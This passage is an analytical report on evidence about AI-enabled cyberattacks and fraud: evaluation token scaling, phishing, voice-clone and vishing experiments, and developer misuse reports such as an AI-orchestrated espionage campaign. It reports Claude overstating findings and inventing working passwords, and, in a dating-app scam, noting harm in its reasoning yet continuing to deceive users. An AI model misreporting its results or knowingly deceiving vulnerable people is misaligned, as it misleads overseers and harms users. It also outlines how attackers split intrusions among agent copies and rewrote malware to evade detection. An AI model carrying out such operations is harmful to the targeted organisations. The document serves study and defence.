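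More realistic tests would carry their own risks. The Hugging Face break-in began as a test, and in August 2026 AISI published an incident report on one of its own exercises, which had put seven models through 122 runs. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that after such containment failures, evaluators should not try to reproduce the most sensitive real systems perfectly. Tests will therefore always leave some uncertainty about how well models can hack live targets.

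### Why the scores may be too low

Evaluators limit how long a model can work, to keep tests affordable and comparable. Attackers don't have to follow these limits. Until late 2025 this made little difference, because most models got stuck early and extra time only raised the cost. But AISI, working with Irregular, found that models released around November 2025 could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than those in typical tests. Models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only when it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

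AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes the relationship as roughly logarithmic, so that each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points:

success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(token budget)

As an illustration, AISI suggests that a model with a 5 per cent success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30 per cent at 50 million. The token budget doubles about 4.6 times over that range, so each doubling adds roughly 5.4 points. The next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens. Larger budgets keep helping, but each equal gain takes twice as many extra tokens as the one before, and the gains must eventually level off because no success rate can exceed 100 per cent.

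AISI's runs with the 50-million-token limit are still cheap compared with skilled labour, costing about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, which also determines whether a phishing message is profitable. This figure can be high for very short runs, because almost none succeed, and for very long ones, because the evaluator has paid for runs that went wrong hours earlier. An attacker who cared about money would choose the run length in between that has the lowest cost per success, which may be much longer than a test with a tight limit allows.

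AISI notes that results from METR suggest the same scaling may not hold for all software engineering tasks. It has also found that the computing an agent needs for a task grows in proportion to the time a skilled person would need, so a task that takes an expert weeks could be expensive even for a model able to do it.

Test results also depend on the software around the model. The consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. When Booz Allen added a cheap piece of software to direct the models' work, the gap between Mythos and the others closed (Constantin, 2026, *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*). A ranking of models can therefore partly reflect how well the testers set them up. AISI accepts that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could have improved its Zero Energy results too. The Astra models'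 completion rate there could not have been higher, but their runs could have been faster and cheaper.

Long runs also become cheaper as open-weight models improve. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed models by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. A 100-million-token run on a practice network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On The Last Ones, however, DeepSeek V4-Pro performed worse than models more than half a year older.

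By December the Chinese company Moonshot AI had an open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, that performed about as well as Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger security than The Last Ones. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 only in June. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) adds that neither model completed the institute's hardest range.

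## Experiments on deceiving people with messages and voices

AISI's Zero Energy network had no real users to deceive, so tests on it left out one of the most common ways to break into a company. Researchers have studied deception separately, by showing people messages or playing them voices and recording what they do. Most of these studies use email, which is cheap to send and easy to measure.

### What web access adds

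Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Go Online*, tested the same models with three levels of web access. At the first level, a model had only what it had learned in training. At the second it could run searches, and at the third it could also open pages and follow links. The team first posted its results in October 2024, so the models it tested (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash) are now old.

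The first task was to collect the contact details of computer science professors at ten leading universities. With full web access, GPT-4o found 570 professors, with email addresses for 95.9 per cent of them and office addresses for 91.2 per cent. Claude named more real professors without the web than with it (795 against 612), but also gave 589 wrong names. Web access helped most with students, who have less about them online, and only the agents that could follow links produced reliable lists of a professor's students. The team counted a contact detail as found if any one of five attempts was right, which makes the agents look more accurate than they would on a single attempt. All the information was already public, but the agents saved the labour of collecting it. An agent with search alone took about nine seconds and cost about 2 cents per person.

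The second task was to write social media posts in the names of 50 professors. Language models then judged whether each post could pass as the professor's own. When the post recommended research on AI, they accepted 75.5 per cent of GPT-4o's attempts without web access and 93.9 per cent with full access. When it made the less likely claim that language models are highly secure against misuse, they accepted 40.8 and 73.5 per cent. In a check, these evaluators agreed with human reviewers more than 90 per cent of the time, but nobody tested the posts on the professors' colleagues or followers, the people a real impersonator would be trying to deceive.

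For the third task, 60 volunteers read phishing emails that the models had written for them and said in a survey what they would do. With web search, the share who said they would click rose from 10 to 20 per cent for GPT-4o and from 21.7 to 26.7 per cent for Claude. These increases amount to only six and three people, so the study is weak evidence about the size of the effect.

In one study, 46.67 per cent of volunteers said they would click on the most successful of seven types of email. Kim and colleagues, who ran the study, write in their summary that agents "boosted" the click rate by that amount, but they had no version of that email written without web access, so they couldn't measure an increase.

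The quality of the emails also depended on what the search found. Up to 40.7 per cent of volunteers who worked outside universities said that nothing in an email matched their real details, compared with at most 12.1 per cent of academics.

### Details that help and details that hurt

In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how much personal detail matters. They asked 180 working adults in the United States for their job title, their duties, a colleague's first name and a shared project. GPT-4o then wrote each person eight phishing emails at four levels of detail, from a mention of the workplace to mentions of the colleague and the project. The participants knew the emails were fake.

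The odds that someone would say they'd click rose by 28 per cent with each level. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the chance itself rose by less than 28 per cent. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 per cent of people said they'd click at the lowest level. The odds would be 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. Three levels up, they would be 1.28³, or about 2.1, times as high. That gives odds of about 0.52, which means about 34 per cent of people would say they'd click.

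Participants rated the emails only 2.4 points out of 100 more convincing with each level. Their comments help explain the small gain. Details that fitted someone's routine made an email more believable, but wrong or vague details made it less so, as did requests that colleagues would not normally make by email. The participants had supplied the details themselves, whereas an attacker would have to find them and would get some wrong.

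### Emails in real inboxes

People don't always correctly predict whether they would click a link in a phishing email. Two studies measured actual clicks on emails sent to participants. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) emailed 101 volunteers, mostly from universities, in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) tested 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its regular security training in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*.

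| Type of email | Clicked: Heiding and colleagues' volunteers | Clicked: Czybik and colleagues' university staff |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by people | 12% | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | Not tested | 3.7% |
| Personalised, written by people | 54% | 24.2% |
| Personalised, written by AI | 54% | 10.0% |
| Personalised, written by AI and corrected by people | 56% | Not tested |

The two studies differ on whether AI matches a skilled human writer. Heiding and colleagues conclude that it does, but they had only about 25 people in each group. Both results were 54 per cent, but with groups that small, the true difference could be more than 25 percentage points in either direction. The comparison also favoured the AI, because its emails drew on a profile of each person's projects and collaborators, while the human experts' emails used only broader facts such as the person's field.

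Czybik and colleagues gave a human expert and language models the same information, which makes this the better test of writing skill, and the human clearly did better. A senior researcher with experience of phishing spent seven minutes on each of 100 emails, and 24 of the 99 people who received one clicked (24 per cent). The AI's emails got 330 clicks from 3,310 sent (10 per cent). But the study tested only one expert, and the AI emails came from fairly small open-weight models, which the team ran on its own computers for privacy and because a cautious attacker might do the same. A stronger model would probably have narrowed the gap. In an earlier trial by Heiding's group, reported in *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams*, 37 per cent of recipients clicked on GPT-4's emails and 74 per cent on human-designed ones.

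The AI's advantage was that it saved labour, as Brundage and colleagues had predicted in 2018. The researcher spent seven minutes on each email and had a 24 per cent click rate, or about two clicks per hour of skilled work. The models took about 45 seconds an email and got roughly eight clicks an hour on a processor that rents for about $2 an hour. They could also have run on many processors at once. The whole process cost about 3 cents an email.

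Czybik and colleagues report that personalisation by AI nearly tripled the click rate, but this probably overstates the effect. They could personalise emails only for staff who had some information online, while most of the generic emails went to staff who had none. In small control groups of staff with information online, between 3.3 and 7.6 per cent clicked on generic emails, depending on the group and the email. The click rate for AI-personalised emails was 10 per cent, which is higher, but usually by much less than a factor of three.

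Staff with the most public information clicked on the AI's emails significantly less often than those with little or a medium amount, who clicked 12.7 and 12.1 per cent of the time respectively. The team compared the emails with the profiles used to write them and found that models given only a few facts used them directly, while models given many tended to paraphrase them and write emails that matched the person less closely. This fits Francia and colleagues' finding that a detail has to suit the recipient. Another possible explanation is that people with a large public presence get more unwanted email and have learned to be careful.

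### Why volunteers differ from targets

Personalised AI emails got clicks from 54 per cent of people in Heiding and colleagues' study and 10 per cent in the other. Much of that gap probably comes from who the recipients were. Heiding and colleagues' volunteers had signed up, for a $5 gift card, to receive what the team called targeted marketing emails. They had told the researchers where they studied or worked and their field, so they were expecting an email from a stranger about their interests.

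The university staff had not volunteered, so they were closer to real targets. But the university regularly runs phishing training and required the researchers to warn staff that an exercise was coming, which probably lowered the click rate. The rate in an unwarned workplace may lie between the two results, though workplaces differ. Czybik and colleagues cite a trial across several organisations in which even generic AI-written emails got click rates above 30 per cent, particularly in smaller companies.

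Surveys have a different problem, because participants don't read the emails under normal working conditions. Someone reading an email in a survey about phishing is looking for signs of fraud and has no other work or deadline, but also risks nothing by choosing "click". Kim and colleagues and Francia and colleagues both chose surveys partly because sending deceptive personal emails to real workplaces raises ethical objections.

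### From a click to a loss

In both inbox trials, the link led to a harmless page that explained the study or asked about it. A real victim would have to do something else after clicking, such as type in a password or approve a payment. Some people also click without being deceived. About 13 per cent of Kim and colleagues' volunteers said they would click on a web-assisted email even though they doubted it was genuine. An employer may also require a second proof of identity at login, which can make a stolen password useless, or limit what each account can access.

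Czybik and colleagues had the university's spam filter let their emails through, so their click rates apply to people whose filter has failed to block the email. When the team exposed the filter to the emails, it flagged only 1 of 3,949, so bypassing it mattered less than it might seem. The emails read like ordinary academic correspondence, with little in their wording to mark them as spam.

Heiding and colleagues had more success using a language model as the filter. In a set of 381 emails, Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified 97.25 per cent of the suspicious ones and raised no false alarms. But only 18 of the emails were legitimate. No company could use a filter that wrongly blocked 15 per cent of legitimate mail, yet such a filter would still have about a 5 per cent chance of getting all 18 right (0.85 to the power of 18).

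These stages multiply together:

expected victims = emails sent × share delivered × click rate × completion rate

The completion rate is the share of those who click who then give the attacker something usable. In an invented example, an attacker sends 10,000 AI-written emails, half of them get past the filter, 10 per cent of recipients click, and 2 per cent of those who click hand over a working password. The expected number of victims is 10,000 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.02, or 10. A skilled person writes 500 emails by hand, which takes nearly 60 hours at seven minutes each. If 24 per cent of recipients click and the other rates stay the same, the expected number of victims is only 1.2, because so few emails were sent.

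Now suppose the workplace notices something the 10,000 emails have in common and blocks all but 1 per cent of them. The AI campaign's expected number of victims falls from 10 to 0.2. Czybik and colleagues note that their own campaign had such a pattern, because it reused a small set of sender names. Large campaigns are more likely to leave such patterns, and one employee who reports an email can protect everyone else. An expected 0.2 victims still means about an 18 per cent chance of at least one. That is little use to a fraudster who needs many payments, but it may be enough for a hacker who needs a single way into the network.

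Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation makes large phishing campaigns up to 50 times more profitable. This estimate depends heavily on what happens after a target clicks the link, which their experiment did not measure.

### Longer conversations

In a romance scam, the offender spends weeks winning the victim's trust before asking for money. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in such operations, many of them trafficking victims forced to do the work. In one operation of about 300 people, 87 per cent of the staff made contact with victims and built trust, mostly through text conversation.

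The team then had 22 volunteers exchange messages with two partners for a week. The volunteers believed that both were people, but one was a language model. They trusted the model more, and 46 per cent did what the model asked, compared with 18 per cent for the human. The difference is large, but it rests on only a handful of people. It also depends on how good the human partners were at gaining trust, and someone who does a stranger a small favour would not necessarily send them their savings.

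The evidence that AI can persuade people to give money is stronger, though it involves an honest cause. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. All the conversations were in text. In a separate experiment on political opinions, the AI's lead over trained debaters disappeared when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. A phone call imposes similar limits, so an advantage in text may not carry over to speech.

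### Recognising a synthetic voice

In listening studies, people judge either whether two recordings are of the same person or whether a voice is human or AI. A clone can pass the first test and fail the second, for example if it has the right timbre but an odd rhythm.

Barrington and colleagues (2025) tested listeners with voice clones from a commercial system. Listeners judged a clone to be the real speaker about 80 per cent of the time. When asked whether a voice was AI-generated, they were right about 60 per cent of the time, not much better than guessing. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) reports these results and adds that training people to listen for particular cues helps only modestly, and that detection software has some of the same weaknesses as human listeners.

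A larger and more recent study found clones less convincing. In *VIPBench* (2026), 1,290 listeners compared pairs of recordings and judged a clone to be the person it copied about 59 per cent of the time. They also mistook two different real speakers for the same person about 26 per cent of the time, so some of the clones' success is ordinary confusion between voices. The studies used different clones and recordings, which could explain the gap between 80 and 59 per cent. Either rate would be worrying if an offender could call many families.

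Neither study placed the voices in a scam. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) did, using 16 short openings of scam calls played to 22 people. Half the clips used stock AI voices that did not imitate anyone in particular, and half were people reading the same scripts. Listeners classified 37.5 per cent of the clips correctly, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

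The team explains this as an inability to tell the two apart, using a standard measure of discrimination:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of AI clips that listeners called AI, F is the share of human clips that they called AI, and z converts each share into standard deviations on a bell curve. A d′ of zero means that listeners can't tell the difference. The team reports a value near zero, which is hard to reconcile with the accuracy of 37.5 per cent. With equal numbers of AI and human clips, that accuracy means that F is 25 percentage points higher than H, which puts d′ at about −0.64 or below and implies that listeners hear a difference but label it the wrong way round.

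The study used only two AI voices and two human readers, and the humans read hesitations such as "um" from a script, which can sound unnatural. So the result may reflect those four voices more than AI speech in general. It does support the narrower point that people were often fairly confident in wrong judgments.

Real victims would probably be worse at spotting fake voices than study participants, who listen in a quiet room and know that some of the voices are fake. Someone who gets a call from what sounds like a frightened relative has no such warning, and is upset and hearing the voice over a phone line. However, victims can also ask the caller a question or ring the relative back, which study participants cannot do.

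### Voice agents on the phone

To run a scam by itself, a voice agent has to hold a conversation and often has to use the victim's accounts. *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams (2024)* tested whether agents could carry out these steps once a victim believed them. The researchers played a gullible victim who went along with everything, ran each scam five times, and checked whether the agent had completed it, for instance by confirming that money had moved between accounts. Because the victim always cooperated, the experiment did not measure how many people would believe the agent.

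In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) tested how people respond to vishing, which is phishing by voice. They paid 240 people to play a secretary at an invented company and gave them invented secrets, such as a password and the chief executive's direct number. Each participant took three calls from an AI agent without knowing that the caller was a machine. Two of the calls were harmless, and in the third the agent tried to get one of the secrets.

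It succeeded with 124 of the 240 participants, or 52 per cent. The team split them into four groups of 60, gave the first no warning and warned each of the others more strongly than the last. In the group with no warning, 46 people gave the secret away. In the most strongly warned group, which had heard that phone fraudsters had already attacked the company, 20 people, or a third, still did. Of the 116 people who kept the secret, 48 did so by putting the caller off, for example by offering to pass the request to a colleague. A workplace can make it a rule to put such callers off, which works whether or not anyone recognises the voice.

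A successful call cost between $0.50 and $1.16, depending on how strongly the team had warned the participants. The study had no group that took calls from a human fraudster, so it does not measure uplift. Participants were also protecting a fictional company's secret, in a job where being helpful seemed to be the point. Real secretaries might be harder to deceive because they have more to lose, or easier because they are busy and have not just watched a video about their duties.

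Figueiredo and colleagues staged the calls because they considered it unethical to take sensitive information from real people. The same objection applies to almost any realistic test of phone fraud, so the public evidence consists of role-play and recordings.

### Emergency call takers

No public experiment appears to have tested whether emergency call takers can recognise a synthetic voice, or whether such a voice changes what they do. Such an experiment would be much harder to justify ethically than a phishing test, because a realistic false call to a working control room would occupy a line that someone else might need and could send armed officers to a real address. Warning the call takers would reduce the danger, but they would then be listening for a fake, as the volunteers in the voice studies were. Researchers would also need a police or ambulance service to release trained staff,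 and the service might not want to publish its weaknesses.

A safer study could play recorded calls to off-duty call takers in a training room. It would measure how well they recognise synthetic speech, but recognising it would only partly settle what they should do. Let p be the probability that an emergency is real, M the harm of ignoring a real one and F the harm of responding to a false one. Sending help does less expected harm than ignoring the call when

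p > F ÷ (F + M)

If ignoring a real emergency is 99 times as harmful as responding to a false one (an invented ratio), a call taker should send someone whenever the chance that the call is real exceeds 1 per cent, even if they are 98 per cent sure it is a hoax. The threshold is higher for an armed response, because a false alarm can then get somebody killed. A synthetic voice isn't proof of a hoax, since some people who cannot speak use a device that speaks for them. A useful experiment would therefore need to measure which response call takers choose and what they check first, as well as whether they can recognise a synthetic voice.

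## What model developers see in their own logs

In the experiments on deception, researchers played the role of offenders. Real offenders often use commercial models that run on the developer's computers, so the developer can keep a record of what each user asked for, what the model wrote and which tools it used. Anthropic and OpenAI publish reports on the misuse they find in these logs.

### How a developer finds misuse

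Some investigations start when a classifier flags a request or answer for signs of prohibited activity. Investigators then read the account's history and look for related accounts. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes one such investigation, which began in mid-September 2025 when a hacking group's sustained activity triggered detection. Anthropic spent the next ten days working out how far the operation reached and banning accounts as it identified them.

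Other investigations start with information from outside the company. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes how the company found accounts belonging to North Korean remote workers through public reporting, then found more by privately exchanging information with partners. OpenAI (2025) linked a group of ChatGPT accounts to hackers whom two security companies had already described. In at least one case, the email address behind an account had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages, which would tie the account's logs to an attack that someone else had recorded.

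Logs show the model's part in an operation better than any other source, as the Hugging Face break-in illustrated. The developer can see whether a user asked for one piece of code or set a goal and left the model to pursue it. Traffic patterns can also indicate what the model was doing. In the 2025 espionage case, Claude received large amounts of data and produced little text, which suggested to Anthropic that the model was analysing stolen files rather than explaining things to a person.

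The developer sees much less once a user takes the model's output elsewhere. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an Iranian actor who used Claude to write and test spyware and phishing pages but not to run live attacks. The logs show what the tools were for, but not how many people they harmed. An agent that carries out an intrusion itself leaves a fuller record, because the model receives the results of its actions. Even then, the log won't show whether the victim later paid a ransom, and it may contain successes that the model made up.

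### Extortion with a programming agent

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from organisations and threaten to publish it unless they paid. The operation potentially affected at least 17 organisations within a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions.

Claude searched for exposed systems, helped during live intrusions, disguised malicious programs and sorted the stolen files. It then analysed victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. The operation was semi-autonomous, because the criminal supplied standing instructions and preferred methods but Claude made some decisions, such as which data to take.

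The notes demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, although Anthropic also mentions demands above $500,000. It does not say how much victims paid. The ransom note and attack summary printed in the report are simulations that show the kind of text Claude produced, so readers cannot check the originals.

Anthropic concluded that one person with AI can now have the impact of a criminal team. The logs support part of this conclusion, because they record one operation that covered several jobs a gang might divide among specialists. They can't show how much the same criminal would have done with ordinary hacking tools.

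The same problem affects Anthropic's findings about the North Korean workers, who had used Claude to fraudulently get and keep remote jobs at technology companies. Work on the visible parts of websites and apps made up 61 per cent of their activity, and other programming another 26 per cent. Anthropic wrote that they seemed unable to do basic technical work or communicate professionally without AI. But logs contain only the tasks people bring to the model, so they may look much the same whether someone can't write a program or just finds it quicker to ask.

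### The 2025 espionage campaign

In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, described a rapid change during 2025 in how offenders used AI. In March, they were copying text out of a chatbot to build malware or phishing messages. After Claude Code came out, they used it to write code faster. By September, one group had Claude carrying out intrusions.

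Anthropic calls this group GTG-1002 and has high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

The hackers had built a program around Claude Code. A person entered a target, and the program divided the attack into small tasks for several copies of Claude. The copies mapped the target's systems, found and tested flaws, collected passwords, moved to other machines and sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. The program kept track of progress between tasks. People approved the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of what to take. According to Anthropic's shorter public summary, people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

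Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. But the estimate leaves out the work of building the program, which Klein called the hardest part and which people did. Suppose each target takes 100 hours of tactical work, of which AI does 85, and people first spend 500 hours on the program. For n targets, AI's share of all the work is

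85n ÷ (100n + 500)

That comes to 14 per cent for one target and 73 per cent for 30. The hours are invented, but they show why a figure like Anthropic's fits a large campaign better than a single attack, and why a group with many targets gains most from automation.

Klein thought the work would otherwise have needed a team of about ten, though this is an investigator's judgement about uplift rather than a measurement. Claude also made mistakes that slowed the hackers down. It often overstated its findings, reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so people had to check its results. Anthropic regarded this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks like the one Google reported a year later.

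### Doubts about the evidence

Outside researchers objected mainly to what Anthropic had left out. Investigators usually publish indicators of compromise, traces such as the addresses of an attacker's computers that other organisations can look for in their own records. Anthropic published none for this campaign. Murray (2025) pointed out in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that organisations therefore could not check whether they too had been victims. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others that had agreements with it.

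Some researchers and AI practitioners went further and called the account "made up", according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025). A security consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* described it as "90% Flex 10% Value". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator who had warned about the attack that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour established companies. A commercial motive is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't settle whether the attack took place.

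Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that the techniques were off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. This does little to weaken Anthropic's main claim, because Anthropic had itself written that the group relied overwhelmingly on existing open-source tools and considered only the way AI coordinated them new. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the case but asked the harder question of which tasks AI had really sped up, compared with standard tools, and how often people had to step in. Anthropic's published examples cover only a small part of this.

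Anthropic also corrected its public summary a day after releasing it, changing the peak speed from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second. A person still couldn't direct each request at that speed, so the correction doesn't undermine the claim that the attack was automated. But an ordinary scanning program can work just as fast, so speed alone doesn't show how much of the decision-making Claude did.

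The public evidence for blaming China is also thin. Klein cited overlaps with earlier Chinese operations and targets that suited China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers kept office hours, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday, but many other employees in China would keep the same schedule. Klein said there was further evidence that he could not disclose. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a state group would use an American company's model, since investigators would probably notice, and suggested that the hackers may have wanted to be seen.

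Anthropic is unlikely to have invented the campaign, since it notified the authorities and affected organisations and has since documented similar methods among other groups. The 80 to 90 per cent figure is less certain, because it depends on Anthropic's own reading of logs it has not published.

### What 832 banned accounts had in common

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) looked for patterns in 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. These accounts give a broader picture of what offenders do than a few striking cases can. The researchers summarised what each account had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, which gave them 13,873 observations.

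| What the account used Claude for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Writing malware and similar tools | 67.3% (560 accounts) |
| Hiding malicious files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Weakening a target's defences | 54.9% |
| Moving through a breached network | 6.5% (54 accounts) |

Most accounts used AI to prepare for attacks, and far fewer used it to move through a victim's network. The malware category is broad and includes tools for automatically managing many online accounts.

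Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding three parts:

risk score = user's threat profile + model's contribution + actual or possible impact

Analysts traditionally multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the whole risk zero. Guru and colleagues add the parts instead, because they wanted their score to pick up someone who had built working malware but had not yet used it on anybody. On an invented scale of 0 to 33 for each part, that person might get 30 + 30 + 0, or 60, whereas multiplying would give zero. The score measures how worrying a case looks, so a rise in scores does not necessarily mean that victims suffered more harm.

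In the first six months, 33.5 per cent of the accounts rated medium risk or higher. In the second six months, 56.1 per cent did. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed to this rise. How much better it would have to be is easy to work out from the odds that an account is one of the riskier ones:

odds among banned accounts = odds among all offenders × (detection rate for riskier offenders ÷ detection rate for others)

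The ratio of riskier offenders to the rest among banned accounts rose from about 0.50 to 1.28. If the mix of offenders had not changed, Anthropic would have had to become about 2.5 times better at catching riskier offenders relative to the rest. That is possible, but it would be a large improvement. Anthropic started building a new classifier after the extortion case and improved others after the espionage campaign, so better detection probably explains part of the rise.

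Guru and colleagues also found a shift in what people asked for. Searching for accounts inside a network became 8.9 per cent more common and automated data theft 6.2 per cent more common, while requests to develop attack tools fell by 12 per cent. This fits a move towards live operations, but the evidence comes from the same banned accounts and so has the same weakness. The sample also cannot establish the study's claim that the number of offenders is growing, because it includes only those accounts banned by Anthropic that had enough detail to analyse.

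The 54 accounts that used Claude to move through networks had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Guru and colleagues call such movement the strongest marker of a high-risk user. Some of the difference may come from the scoring itself, which weights it heavily.

The number of techniques an account used was a much poorer guide to its risk. GTG-1002 got the maximum risk score of 100 but used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It stood out because its program let Claude link those techniques with little human help, and the MITRE catalogue has no entry for linking techniques in this way.

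### A spy, a criminal group and an activist

Anthropic's next collection of cases, published in September 2026, covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In three of them, very different people used agents in similar ways.

The first was a Russian espionage operation that Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a group of Russian state hackers. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Claude helped run phishing campaigns, executed commands on victims' systems and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When security products detected the group's malware, agents rewrote it until it was no longer detected. People made each targeting decision and adjusted the automated steps when necessary. The group copied mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components and stole the development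 software for a drone's vision system. It also took more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government authority.

Several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it, were motivated by money. One affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The affiliate also copied login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. Operators in the wider group took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and posted it on a public website to press for a ransom. At an energy company, they claimed they could control electric car chargers in customers' homes, a claim Anthropic reports but does not confirm.

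A lone French-speaking activist targeted European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers. AI agents did reconnaissance, reviewed code and checked findings from different AI models. The activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets and took 12 to 26 gigabytes of data, including records of party donors and members. Claude also helped build a dark web search engine where visitors could search by name for people linked to a political movement. The activist used API keys stolen from other customers, so the activity appeared under those customers' accounts.

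The activist's success rate of at least one in three is hard to compare with GTG-1002's handful of successes out of 30 targets. A party's website is probably easier to break into than a large technology company, and Anthropic may not have counted targets the same way in both reports.

More automation did not always mean more harm. Anthropic notes that a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. Across the cases, people still chose most of the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them.

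### Fake partners and fake discounts

The largest fraud case in the September report involved a network of more than 20 dating apps. A studio in China advertised the apps as fully human, but about three in four of the profiles users saw were AI personas. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 of these personas talking to at least 25,000 people. Users paid for more messages once they used up their allowance.

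Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages for the personas in two weeks, which is up to 94 for each person, or nearly seven a day. The studio paid people to do what Claude could not, such as appear on video calls, and a second company's model suggested replies for them. Software therefore did most of the trust-building, which occupied most of the staff in the romance scam operation that Gressel and colleagues described.

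The deception was hard to see from a single conversation, because the studio's instructions looked like those for an ordinary companion app. Claude stayed in character in nearly all the exchanges Anthropic sampled. In a few, Claude noted the harm in its written reasoning, including when users mentioned serious illness or acute distress, but carried on. Anthropic counted how many people talked to the personas but gives no total for what they spent.

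A second group, which spoke Russian and Ukrainian, sold what it claimed was discounted access to Claude. Customers reached a different company's model, while the group's software stole their Anthropic login details for resale. AI was mainly the bait in this fraud, so the case provides little evidence of how useful a model is to a fraudster.

### How much is new

OpenAI's reports describe more deception and fewer network intrusions. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) mostly covers scams and covert attempts to influence opinion. In August, OpenAI banned accounts connected to scam operations in the Cambodian town of Poipet, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. The criminals had used ChatGPT for romance fraud, fake investments and police impersonation scams. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*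 (October 2026) describes Russian and Iranian operations that used invented journalists and a fake think tank.

Each company chooses which cases to publish, and its products affect what kinds of misuse it sees. Of the 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, 80 per cent had misused Claude Code, a tool well suited to work on computer systems. The published cases therefore don't show that hackers prefer Claude and fraudsters prefer ChatGPT.

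OpenAI and Anthropic agree more closely on what AI has changed. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that offenders added AI to their existing methods rather than building new ones around it. The following February, OpenAI wrote that offenders typically combined AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts. Anthropic described the attacks in its September 2026 report as familiar ones that had become cheaper and faster.

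That summary needs some qualification. The French-speaking activist broke into at least four websites through a previously undocumented flaw. A Chinese group whose members included two undergraduates used agents to search security products and network equipment for unknown flaws, and one of its automated processes found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Attackers have long exploited software flaws, but a steady supply of new ones could make these attacks much harder to stop. Anthropic also puts more emphasis than OpenAI on agents carrying out whole sequences of work by themselves.

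In July 2026, Microsoft investigators published a report on a technique they named CaptiveCrunch, which used hotel Wi-Fi to deliver malware to guests. Anthropic says the Russian group used the same technique. Microsoft, working from different evidence, had therefore described part of the operation two months before Anthropic did. This supports Anthropic's account of the theft more than its account of Claude's role in it.

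### Who is missing from the logs

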